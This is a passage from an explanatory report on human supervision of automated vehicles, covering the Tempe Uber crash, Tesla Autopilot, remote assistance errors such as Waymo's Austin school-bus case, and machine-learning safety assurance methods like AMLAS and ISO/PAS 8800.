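Removing the second operator from the car probably weakened the video checks too. ATG encouraged operators to report each other, and managers usually opened a video in response to such a report. With operators working alone, ATG lost the person most likely to witness a violation, as well as a second person watching the road.

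Investigators found no sign that anyone at ATG had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. Nobody had reported or reprimanded her, and she received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. ATG based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could judge without knowing whether she watched the road.

### Stopping distance in Tempe

A car travelling at 45 mph covers 66 feet a second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity (32.2 feet per second squared), the distances are:

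Reaction: 66 × 1.5 = 99 feet

Braking: 66² ÷ (2 × 0.7 × 32.2) = about 97 feet

Total: about 196 feet

The operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from about 350 feet away, the distance at which the software first detected her. By these figures, an attentive driver who noticed her at once could have stopped with 154 feet to spare, or 2.3 seconds of travel.

The real margin may have been smaller. At 350 feet the car was finishing a curve, and the NTSB pointed out that drivers in a curve do not usually scan outside their own lane. Even an attentive driver might have noticed Herzberg only when the road straightened, about 243 feet from her. That would have left a margin of 47 feet, or 0.7 seconds. However, the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which shortens the stopping distance to about 173 feet and raises the smaller margin to 1.1 seconds.

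These figures are for someone who is driving. If supervising adds the 0.6 to 1.1 seconds that Lee and colleagues measured, an operator who first saw Herzberg at 243 feet would have had almost no margin. With the longest delay and the gentler braking, the car would have hit her at about 21 mph instead of 39, unless the slowing gave her time to walk clear. Simulator results transfer only roughly to the road, but these suggest that ATG was relying on a safeguard with little room for error even when the operator was paying attention.

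On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A three-second glance that began as the road straightened would have used up all the time available. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road, without harm.

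Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The software could warn her only about problems it detected. As the car approached Herzberg, it detected none until 1.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had to notice the failure without help.

### Tesla's customers as supervisors

A Tesla customer using Autopilot has the same basic task as a test operator, but without the training, supervision or pay. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the NTSB, Sumwalt (2019) described four crashes between May 2016 and March 2019 in which Autopilot was engaged, three of them fatal. In the first fatal crash, near Williston, Florida, a Model S drove into a lorry crossing the highway.

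Tesla judged whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the turning force their hands applied to the steering wheel. During the Williston trip, the system detected this force for only 2% of the time Autopilot was active. Sumwalt objected to both the low figure and the measure. Driving depends mostly on sight, and a hand on the wheel is little indication of where the driver is looking. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. The other five replied with the steps they were taking, but Tesla had not officially responded by November 2019.

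Tesla's cars penalised inattention. One owner interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) recalled forgetting to nudge the wheel as required while listening to music or talking on the phone. About twice, the car had flashed, beeped and then locked the driver out of Autopilot until it was parked. A lockout gives drivers a reason to respond to the prompts, but they can nudge the wheel while looking at a phone.

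The NTSB also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla's guidance said Autopilot was for divided highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, but the software let drivers engage it on any road with adequate lane markings, including the Williston highway, where vehicles could cross. The NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that operational design limits did not apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot was in a fatal crash in very similar circumstances in Delray Beach, Florida.

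Tesla's reply has some merit, because a driver can see fog or roadworks that a map does not show. But Sumwalt noted that level 2 systems could already identify the type of road, so Tesla could have blocked the clearly unsuitable roads and left the driver to judge the rest. A written warning depends on every driver remembering the limit on every trip, whereas a software restriction would have enforced it.

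The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, told the NTSB that it had no plans to check whether manufacturers restricted their systems in this way, but would act if it found a pattern of defects. Sumwalt called this misguided because it meant waiting for harm. NHTSA later investigated Autopilot and concluded that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023, seven years after the Williston crash, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on drivers. In April 2024, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

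Tesla also used paid supervisors when it began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, placing an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the ride. Someone in that seat may be more attentive than a customer, but has no steering wheel or brake pedal. In Tempe, an extra second between seeing the hazard and slowing the car could have left too little time to avoid the crash.

### The moral crumple zone

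The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people who supervise automated systems. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an accident can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Dobbe cites her work to warn that human oversight can leave front-line operators answerable for failures they have little or no control over. He adds Leveson's principle that operator error is a product of the environment, so reducing error means changing the conditions operators work in.

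The Tempe operator only partly fits the description. She could have put the phone away and braked, but she had no control over the staffing of the car, the missing alert or the managers' failure to watch her videos. Although others shared in causing the crash, the legal consequences fell mainly on her. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. A criminal court has to judge individual conduct, and she clearly broke the rules, but such a conviction does not improve the supervision of other operators.

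After the Williston crash, Tesla said in its first public statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the lorry against a bright sky, and stressed the driver's duty to stay engaged. The NTSB accepted that the driver had made errors, but it also found that Autopilot's design, which only Tesla could change, had let him rely on it too much by allowing him to disengage for long periods and to use it outside Tesla's guidance.

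Courts can divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the company. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed a woman. The driver was using Autopilot and had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned him two thirds of the responsibility for her death and Tesla one third. Including punitive damages, Tesla owed about $243 million. Tesla said the verdict was wrong and that it would appeal, arguing that the driver alone was at fault because he was speeding and had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. That is a serious argument about this crash, but it does not address the broader complaint that Tesla had done too little to keep drivers attentive.

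Blaming the software alone can be just as misleading. Raji and Dobbe (2020), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, observe that press coverage of the Tempe and Williston crashes focused on what the software had failed to recognise. Both products were effectively being tested in public, so people should have expected them to fail. The important question was why the safeguards around the products did not work. Raji and Dobbe overstate the NTSB's finding when they say it named ATG's safety culture as the official cause in Tempe. The NTSB treated that culture as underlying the contributing factors.

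### Testing the countermeasures

After the crash, ATG installed cameras that tracked where operators were looking. If an operator looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. How much the chime would have helped in Tempe depends on how soon it sounded. The operator there looked down about six seconds before impact. A chime two seconds later would have left her roughly 260 feet, enough to stop. After three seconds she would have had just under 200 feet, about the distance she needed to stop. After four seconds she would have had about 130 feet, and the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

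The report to the supervisor might have done more good. The 26.5-second glance came more than 23 minutes before the crash, early enough for a supervisor who saw the report promptly to call her back. Operators who know about such reports also have a strong reason to leave their phones alone. However, gaze monitoring measures only where the eyes point. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the supervisors looked at hazards as early as the drivers did but still acted later.

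A second person in the car can watch the road, notice when the first one stops watching, and take over the recording. If each person looked away 34% of the time, independently of the other, both would be looking away only about 12% of the time. But two colleagues on a quiet night shift are unlikely to be independent, because they may talk to each other, grow bored together or each assume that the other is watching. The second person also cannot brake, and giving a spoken warning takes up some of the time available. ATG's arrangement before October 2017 was less protective than it sounds, because the tagger had to attend to a laptop.

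ATG originally limited driving time to ten hours, with a break after at most four and a half. It later cut time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. The new limits are sensible protection against tiredness, but they would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The attention of Greenlee's participants declined within 40 minutes, so operators probably cannot sustain their initial level of attention for two hours.

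Random audits would have taken little effort and might have worked well. The operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, so ten still images taken at random from that part of the trip would have had a 98% chance of showing her looking down at least once. One image of an operator looking down might only show her using the tablet, but three or four out of ten would justify watching the video. ATG had about 16 operators for each supervisor in Tempe, so at ten images per operator, each supervisor would have had about 160 to look at. The calculation assumes that her earlier trips resembled the last one, which no one appears to have checked.

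Even good audits show only whether operators follow the rules. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) argues that anyone justifying a road test must consider how effective human supervisors are in practice, given the failures the system is likely to produce. A company could measure this on a closed track by making the car fail without warning, late in a long and uneventful drive, and recording how many operators stop in time. Testing operators just after training, when they expect trouble, would overestimate their effectiveness. If one operator in five misses the failure, the company should assume its operators will catch four failures in five and design the rest of the car accordingly.

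## Remote assistance and its errors

Once a company takes the test operator out of the car, the people who assist the car work at desks that may be thousands of miles away. They know only what the vehicle sends them about a scene. The software alerts them when it requires help, so they do not have to watch a machine that rarely fails. However, they have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds and give an answer that the software will use correctly, which is difficult.

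Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. The companies chose what to reveal, so the letters are better evidence of how they intend remote assistance to work than of how well it works.

### From request to answer

A vehicle usually requests help when its software detects an unusual or ambiguous situation. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of a driverless truck that reaches an unusual road closure. When a Motional robotaxi detects confusing traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends its agents a description of the situation and a proposed plan. According to Waymo's letter, its software may request more context even when it could confidently proceed, and some requests only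 check whether the car is occupied or clean.

Motional's agents see feeds from exterior cameras and sensors but not from the cabin. Zoox shows its agents what the vehicle's sensors detect and the software's planned next action. Depending on the company and the request, an agent can answer a question, approve the plan or suggest another path. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, which the software would not otherwise make. Some agents have wider duties. After a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

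The software then decides whether to act on the advice. In one example that Waymo gave Markey, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes workstations with a 360-degree camera view, a wheel, pedals and a headset for outside sounds. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of remote driving to network delay and physical separation, which make it hard to judge speed, acceleration and slope. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), which analysed driving data from Las Vegas, also found problems with delay and with visual displays that replace the feel of the car. Research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car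 at 30 mph travels 13 feet, can make remote driving dangerous.

Some companies allow a limited form of remote driving. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets trained agents prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

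### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), uses video to reconstruct what happened next. An empty Waymo car travelling east was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

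The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and none crashed.

The other five vehicles did no better than Waymo's. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. Even if he is right, the software had correctly stopped the car in this case, and the agent's answer undid the stop.

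The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these facts in March 2026. The case is one of a series of bus violations in Austin, over which Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that investigators had added another, from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 or early 2028. The preliminary report does not include what the agent saw, how long they looked, or whether the screen offered any answer besides "Yes" and "No".

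### How a wrong answer gets through

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An agent would answer "No" if they thought it was not a school bus or thought its signals were off, and might also answer "No" if they could not see any signals. *When Stopping Fails* argues that companies must formalise guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it safely and without ambiguity. Software can easily process a yes-or-no reply, but this one did not show the agent's reason. If Waymo had asked separately about the lights and the stop arms, the agent would have had to look for each. A "cannot tell" option that kept the car stationary would have covered cases where the agent had a poor view.

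The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. A mistaken "Yes" delays a car for a minute or so, while a mistaken "No" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. Software should therefore need stronger evidence to go than to stay, and how much a "No" is worth depends on what the sensors have already detected. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 95%, and agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

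(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = about 28%.

If the software started at 50%, the result would be 2%. These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not published how certain Waymo's software was. But if the software treats every "No" as permission to go, it will sometimes discard its own good evidence. A second agent who also answered "No" would bring the 28% down to less than 1% if the two agents' errors were independent. The errors probably would not be independent, because both agents would be looking at the same video.

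*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that every company claimed its software would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The claim is more credible for suggested paths than for answers to factual questions. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can still detect the cyclist. In Austin, the software had asked the agent for a fact, and it may have had little to check the answer against. The incident suggests that Waymo's checks on suggested paths offer much less protection against a wrong answer to a factual question, though it does not show that they fail for the paths themselves.

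Markey's staff also asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither the lack of a US licence nor a delay seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents with foreign licences are in the Philippines. A delay could explain the answer only if the agent was seeing the scene from before the stop arms came out, but the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the prompt.

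Poor images are a more likely cause. A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a still picture or jerky video can make it look switched off. The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and assumed the bus was not loading. Both explanations are guesses until the NTSB publishes more.

### Staffing, delays and training

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The table shows what the seven companies disclosed in their letters and in later messages to Markey's staff.

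| Company | Location of agents | One-way network delay (milliseconds) | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 (US), 250 (abroad) | 9 hours |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | 7 hours 45 minutes |
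| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not disclosed |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to the agent, 80 to the vehicle | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | 12 hours |

Although there are 43 vehicles for each agent, agents do not monitor them continuously, so their workload depends on the number of requests. None of the seven companies disclosed that number. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each agent on duty. An agent would handle three or four requests an hour if one ride in ten led to a request, and one every 106 seconds if every ride did.

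Averages like these don't show the busiest moments. Waymo assigns each request to an agent certified for that type, so a queue can form for one kind of question while other agents are free. A single event in a city can also leave many vehicles needing help at once. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes a power outage in San Francisco that left many robotaxis stopped in busy streets. Such an outage can increase requests while weakening the connections that carry them, so it is a common cause in the sense used earlier.

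Waymo told Markey that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time. The agent must account for most of that, since a round trip over even the overseas connection takes only about half a second. Waymo did not give a worst-case time.

Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo tests its agents on each type of request, uses recordings of real events in training, and recertifies everyone every six months. In 2025 the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice for remote assistance. The audit is good evidence that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, but weaker evidence about how often agents answer wrongly, for which Waymo's letter gives no figure.

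Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. A computer can time every request, but a person has to check whether an answer was right, and Waymo reviews a sample. Agents who know this may hurry. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns. This protects the next vehicle, but it gives agents a reason to keep quiet about errors that no reviewer has noticed, which is the problem with blame that Reason described. Aurora told Markey that it does not retaliate against employees who report safety concerns, and that its investigations of user errors can lead to changes in the agents' tools. Aurora's approach is more likely to reveal a badly worded prompt.

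In Reason's terms, the agent's "No" was the active failure. The double question and a software design that allowed the vehicle to act on the answer were latent conditions, and time pressure or a poor picture may have been others. Retraining the agent would leave these conditions in place for whoever took the next request.

### Is assistance advisory and rare?

Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. It says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. This is plausible, and counting every request would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. But Waymo could avoid this by publishing the number of answers its cars acted on. Motional disclosed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about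 90% in 2022 to about 6%. That shows progress on one kind of problem, though the share could fall even if total interactions rose.

The companies also maintain that their vehicles are safe without assistance. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A vehicle that cannot continue seeks a stable stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Stopping is not always safe, because a stopped vehicle can block a road. *When Stopping Fails* describes incidents in which first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the vehicle themselves. Even where stopping is safe, a system that handles the absence of a reply safely may still act on a wrong one, as in Austin, where the car was stationary and obeying the law until the reply arrived.

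Rare errors also add up across a large fleet. Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If 5,000 encounters led to 500 questions and remote agents answered 1% of those questions wrongly, they would give five wrong answers a week.

Markey has asked NHTSA for federal oversight of remote assistance. His office also announced he would introduce legislation on agents' location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting. Limits on delay are important for remote driving but less so for assistance, because assistance takes seconds and the overseas connection adds a tenth of a second each way. A rule on location would not have prevented the Austin error. Markey has a better case for requiring agents to hold US driving licences, because road rules differ between countries, although Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local rules.

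Reporting requirements would probably do the most good, provided they cover wrong answers as well as the number of requests. A regulator who received only the number of requests would not have learned that the agent in the Austin exchange answered wrongly. Companies could estimate how often agents err by mixing recorded scenes with known answers, including scenes of buses with their lights flashing, into the agents' ordinary work. If agents answered 1,000 varied bus scenes without a mistake, the company could be fairly confident that they err on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such scenes.

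## How machine learning development creates hidden faults

Test operators, customers and remote assistants all compensate for errors in the driving software. Some of those errors come from ordinary programming. In Tempe, the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions was written in code, where a reviewer could have found it. Other errors come from the way engineers trained the software, so no line of code causes them.

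### What takes the place of a specification

A programmer writing a speed limiter works from a specification, and a reviewer can check the code against it. Nobody can write a complete specification for a pedestrian detector, because it would have to define the right output for every image a camera might produce. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that training data take the place of a detailed specification. Even the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the software must detect one, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. If engineers do not answer these questions, the answers will depend on how the detector happens to be trained.

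Data collection causes some hidden faults. A manager who sends out the recording cars only on weekday mornings will get few images of dusk or of crowds leaving a stadium. Training stores what it extracts from the images as millions of numbers called weights, and nobody can tell from these which scenes were missing. Simulated images leave different gaps. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency braking system for pedestrians in a simulator and found that synthetic data particularly limited the validity of their negative examples, the images of things that are not pedestrians.

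People then label the objects in each image, following written instructions. The instructions have to cover difficult cases, such as a child whose legs are just visible beneath a parked van. If the company pays per image and hurried workers skip such cases, the model learns to treat half-hidden children as background.

Before labelling starts, somebody also has to choose the object categories. A short list makes labelling cheaper and more consistent, but labellers then mark everything outside it as "other" or leave it unlabelled.

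The training algorithm adjusts a model's weights to improve a score called the training objective. If the objective penalizes missing a child and missing a traffic cone equally, the algorithm will favor weights that detect two more cones but miss one more child. Engineers usually train several versions of the model and pick the one that scores best on some formula. Borg and colleagues learned that this formula encodes essential trade-offs, so the whole project team has to agree on it.

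Finally, engineers choose decision thresholds. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and the car ignores objects that score below the threshold. According to Burton, a score of 0.8 should mean the detection is right about 80% of the time, but a network can be overconfident. If passengers complain about sudden braking and engineers raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, a reviewer can see the new number in the code but cannot tell from it which people the car will now ignore.

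### A rare object with no label

This example is invented. A company is preparing robotaxis for a seaside town with many elderly residents. To save time, managers reuse the object categories from an earlier project: car, lorry, bus, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian and traffic cone. The recording cars occasionally film people on mobility scooters, who fit none of these categories. The company instructs workers to leave such objects unlabelled, so training treats them as background and penalises the model whenever it reports one. As a result, the company unintentionally trains its software to overlook people on mobility scooters.

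Engineers then test the model on images they had set aside. These contain 99,950 labelled objects, of which the model finds 98,950, or 99.0%. They also contain 50 people on mobility scooters, but the test cannot count a miss where there is no label. If the model did report one of these people, the test would record a false detection. Suppose a sceptical engineer labels the 50 by hand and runs the test again:

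| Objects in the test (invented) | Number | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original categories | 99,950 | 98,950 | 99.0% |
| People on mobility scooters | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 100,000 | 98,960 | 98.96% |

Counting the scooters lowers the average by 0.04 percentage points. If the model had missed all 50, the average would still be 98.95%.

The average also doesn't show how the errors cluster. The car examines many images a second, so a single miss rarely matters. If the model misses an ordinary object in 1% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 100 billion billion. For a scooter, which it misses in 80% of images, the chance is about 11%. Both figures are too low, because consecutive images look alike and the model tends to repeat its mistakes. But even at 11%, a fleet that meets five scooters in its path each day would miss one ten times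 in a row about every other day.

For months there are no crashes, because the cars' lidar also detects solid objects and the software brakes for them whatever they are. Then several cars brake hard for drifting plastic bags, and engineers raise the threshold for unclassified lidar detections. One evening a man in dark clothes crosses the road on his scooter. The camera model doesn't detect him, the weak lidar detection falls below the new threshold, and the car brakes too late. Investigators would have to trace the crash back to a list of seven categories that managers had reused to save time, because they would find no broken part or programming error.

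Before finalizing the categories, the company could have found the gap with little effort by asking residents and road engineers who uses the town's roads, then searching the recordings for each kind of road user.

### Burton's causal model

Burton traces a safety failure back to a cause, such as a gap in the training data, that creates an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition, meaning an input that exposes the insufficiency, then produces an error in the model's output. The error becomes a safety failure only if later checks do not compensate for it. In the invented example, the cause was the category list, the trigger was the man on the scooter, the error was the missing detection, and the lidar check with its raised threshold failed to compensate.

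To define what the model must achieve, Burton uses a contract. For every input *i*,

A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*)).

A stands for assumptions about the surroundings, M(*i*) is the system's output, and G is a guarantee about that output. For the seaside town, A might be "a dry street with a speed limit of 30 mph", and G might be "the system detects every person within 40 metres in at least one of any five consecutive images". Engineers cannot prove this for every possible input, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

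P(G holds, given A) ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability. The true value depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly. In practice engineers count failures in a sample, so the result is only as good as the sample.

Burton therefore combines four kinds of evidence. Engineers measure the failure rate directly, test for particular insufficiencies, measure what share of errors the checks catch during operation, and improve the design where the results fall short. He argues that no single kind is normally enough. He also warns that standard benchmark averages are of limited use, because a missed person may be more serious than a false alarm and harder for later checks to detect. Part of his analysis of a pedestrian detector shows where protection is available:

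| Error | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | None listed |
| Wrong class | Overconfident scores | Recalibrated scores | None listed |
| Missed person | Sensitivity to small changes in the image | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates of robustness |
| Missed person | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensors |
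| False detection | Conditions differ from the training data | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Where a cell is empty, engineers have only the remaining measure to rely on. The analysis helps find these gaps, but Burton does not test it on a working vehicle. He concedes that going from the evidence to a claim about real failures takes a "leap of faith", which engineers should make as small as possible.

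### Hazard analysis for learned perception

Burton's chain starts from causes, but engineers also need to find out which errors would be dangerous. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapt HAZOP, a method the chemical industry developed to analyse flows through pipes. Analysts apply a list of guidewords to each piece of information that perception passes to the planning software. The guidewords include "not" (an object is missed), "as well as" (an object is reported that does not exist), "other than" (the class is wrong), "late" and "intermittent". For each combination, analysts record the hazard, its consequences on different roads and its possible causes. They can then write a safety requirement to reduce the risk.

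For example, a lane-centring system has to recognise which part of the scene the car can drive on. The guide word "as well as" prompts analysts to consider that the system might also accept an area beside the road. On a motorway the car could then drift onto the hard shoulder, but in a town it could enter a cycle lane or mount the pavement. A single accuracy score would count these errors equally.

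Molloy and McDermid focus on the point where the perception system passes its description of the surroundings to the planner, because the planner cannot check that description against anything else. They added the guide word "intermittent" after studying real malfunctions, and they cite the changing classifications in Tempe as an example. In the hypothetical seaside town, an analyst who applied the guide word "not" to "people in the road" would have had to ask which people the model might miss.

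The method depends on the analysts' imagination, and the number of combinations can become unmanageable. It is also better at finding dangerous errors than at explaining them. In the lane-centring analysis, "incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears repeatedly as a cause, but an engineer cannot tell from this whether to change the labels, the data or the threshold. Burton's model is more helpful for explaining errors.

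### AMLAS, from requirements to deployment

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for organising such work. AMLAS has six stages, each producing part of the component's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use.

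1. Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. They translate these into requirements that they can test on a model.
3. They specify, collect and check the data.
4. They train the model and test it internally.
5. They verify the model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. They install it in the vehicle's system and test the two together.

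A problem at any stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. Meaning is most easily lost in the stage 2 translation. Hawkins and colleagues start with a requirement that the component identify pedestrians at a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. One resulting model requirement is that every box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the person. A model that drew no boxes at all would meet this requirement, so engineers also need a limit on missed pedestrians.

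Borg and colleagues believe that theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not designed it. The method calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even for a braking system limited to very narrow conditions. They published the system and its safety case, so others can check the argument. Their work shows that an outside team can complete the process, but the system ran only in a simulator, so the work provides little evidence about safety on real roads.

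AMLAS also assumes that the vehicle-level requirements given to the component are correct, and leaves proof of this to the safety case for the whole vehicle. If those requirements omit mobility scooters, engineers could complete all six stages carefully and still miss them, although they would have another chance to notice the omission in stage 3.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Carmakers already had two main safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

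Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who work at the chip company Qualcomm, describe its main additions in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Engineers must manage a dataset through its own life cycle, from requirements to maintenance, and analyse it for gaps that could affect safety. They must link each AI safety requirement to the matching data requirement in both directions. After release, the company must monitor the system and re-approve any modified version before it returns to operation.

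Abbaspour and colleagues also describe how a formal rating can hide a fault. Under ISO 26262, developers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Components with a low rating need only ordinary quality management, and developers often exclude them from further safety analysis. The paper's example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, the car may offer the feature where it does not work. The hazard received a low rating because the driver was responsible for checking the road, even though the car's offer signals to the driver that the road is suitable.

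To control this hazard, the paper derives numerical requirements for the software that recognises the permitted road. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It updates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each update counts as a classification, the 99% limit alone would allow 1,800 errors over that period. The paper presents the numbers only as a proof of concept, but they illustrate why a requirement needs a maximum error rate per hour or per mile as well as a percentage accuracy.

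There is still little evidence of how companies use ISO/PAS 8800. For the master's thesis *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 18 industry professionals and researchers, mostly in Sweden. They found no formal application of the specification, which contains 49 mandatory requirements, although some interviewees were familiar with it. Interviewees also described shortcuts under older standards. One claimed that everybody says they comply with ISO 26262 but nobody carries out a particular analysis it requires. The sample is too small to show how common such shortcuts are, but the interviewees had little reason to invent them.

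Other work questions the specification's content. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems. This gap resembles the one at the start of AMLAS, and it is serious because the component's test results mean little without a justified target error rate. The specification is easier to apply to simpler tasks. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it with ISO 26262 for software that estimates a battery's charge, and finds the two sufficient for a system without complex sensors. By contrast, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds existing solutions under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

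### Retraining that undoes earlier fixes

When a programmer changes a function, a reviewer can compare the old and new code and look for other functions that depend on it. But retraining can change every weight in a model, and nobody can tell which behaviour has changed by reading the new weights.

Suppose the company in the seaside town adds a category for mobility scooters and retrains its model. Version 2 finds 45 of the 50 people on scooters. Months later, engineers add thousands of night-time images of lorries and train version 3, which finds 99.3% of objects in the original categories, up from 99.0%, but only 35 of the 50 people on scooters. The overall average rises by 0.29 percentage points, because 300 additional ordinary objects outweigh ten lost people. A manager who chose by the average would release version 3. (These numbers are also invented.)

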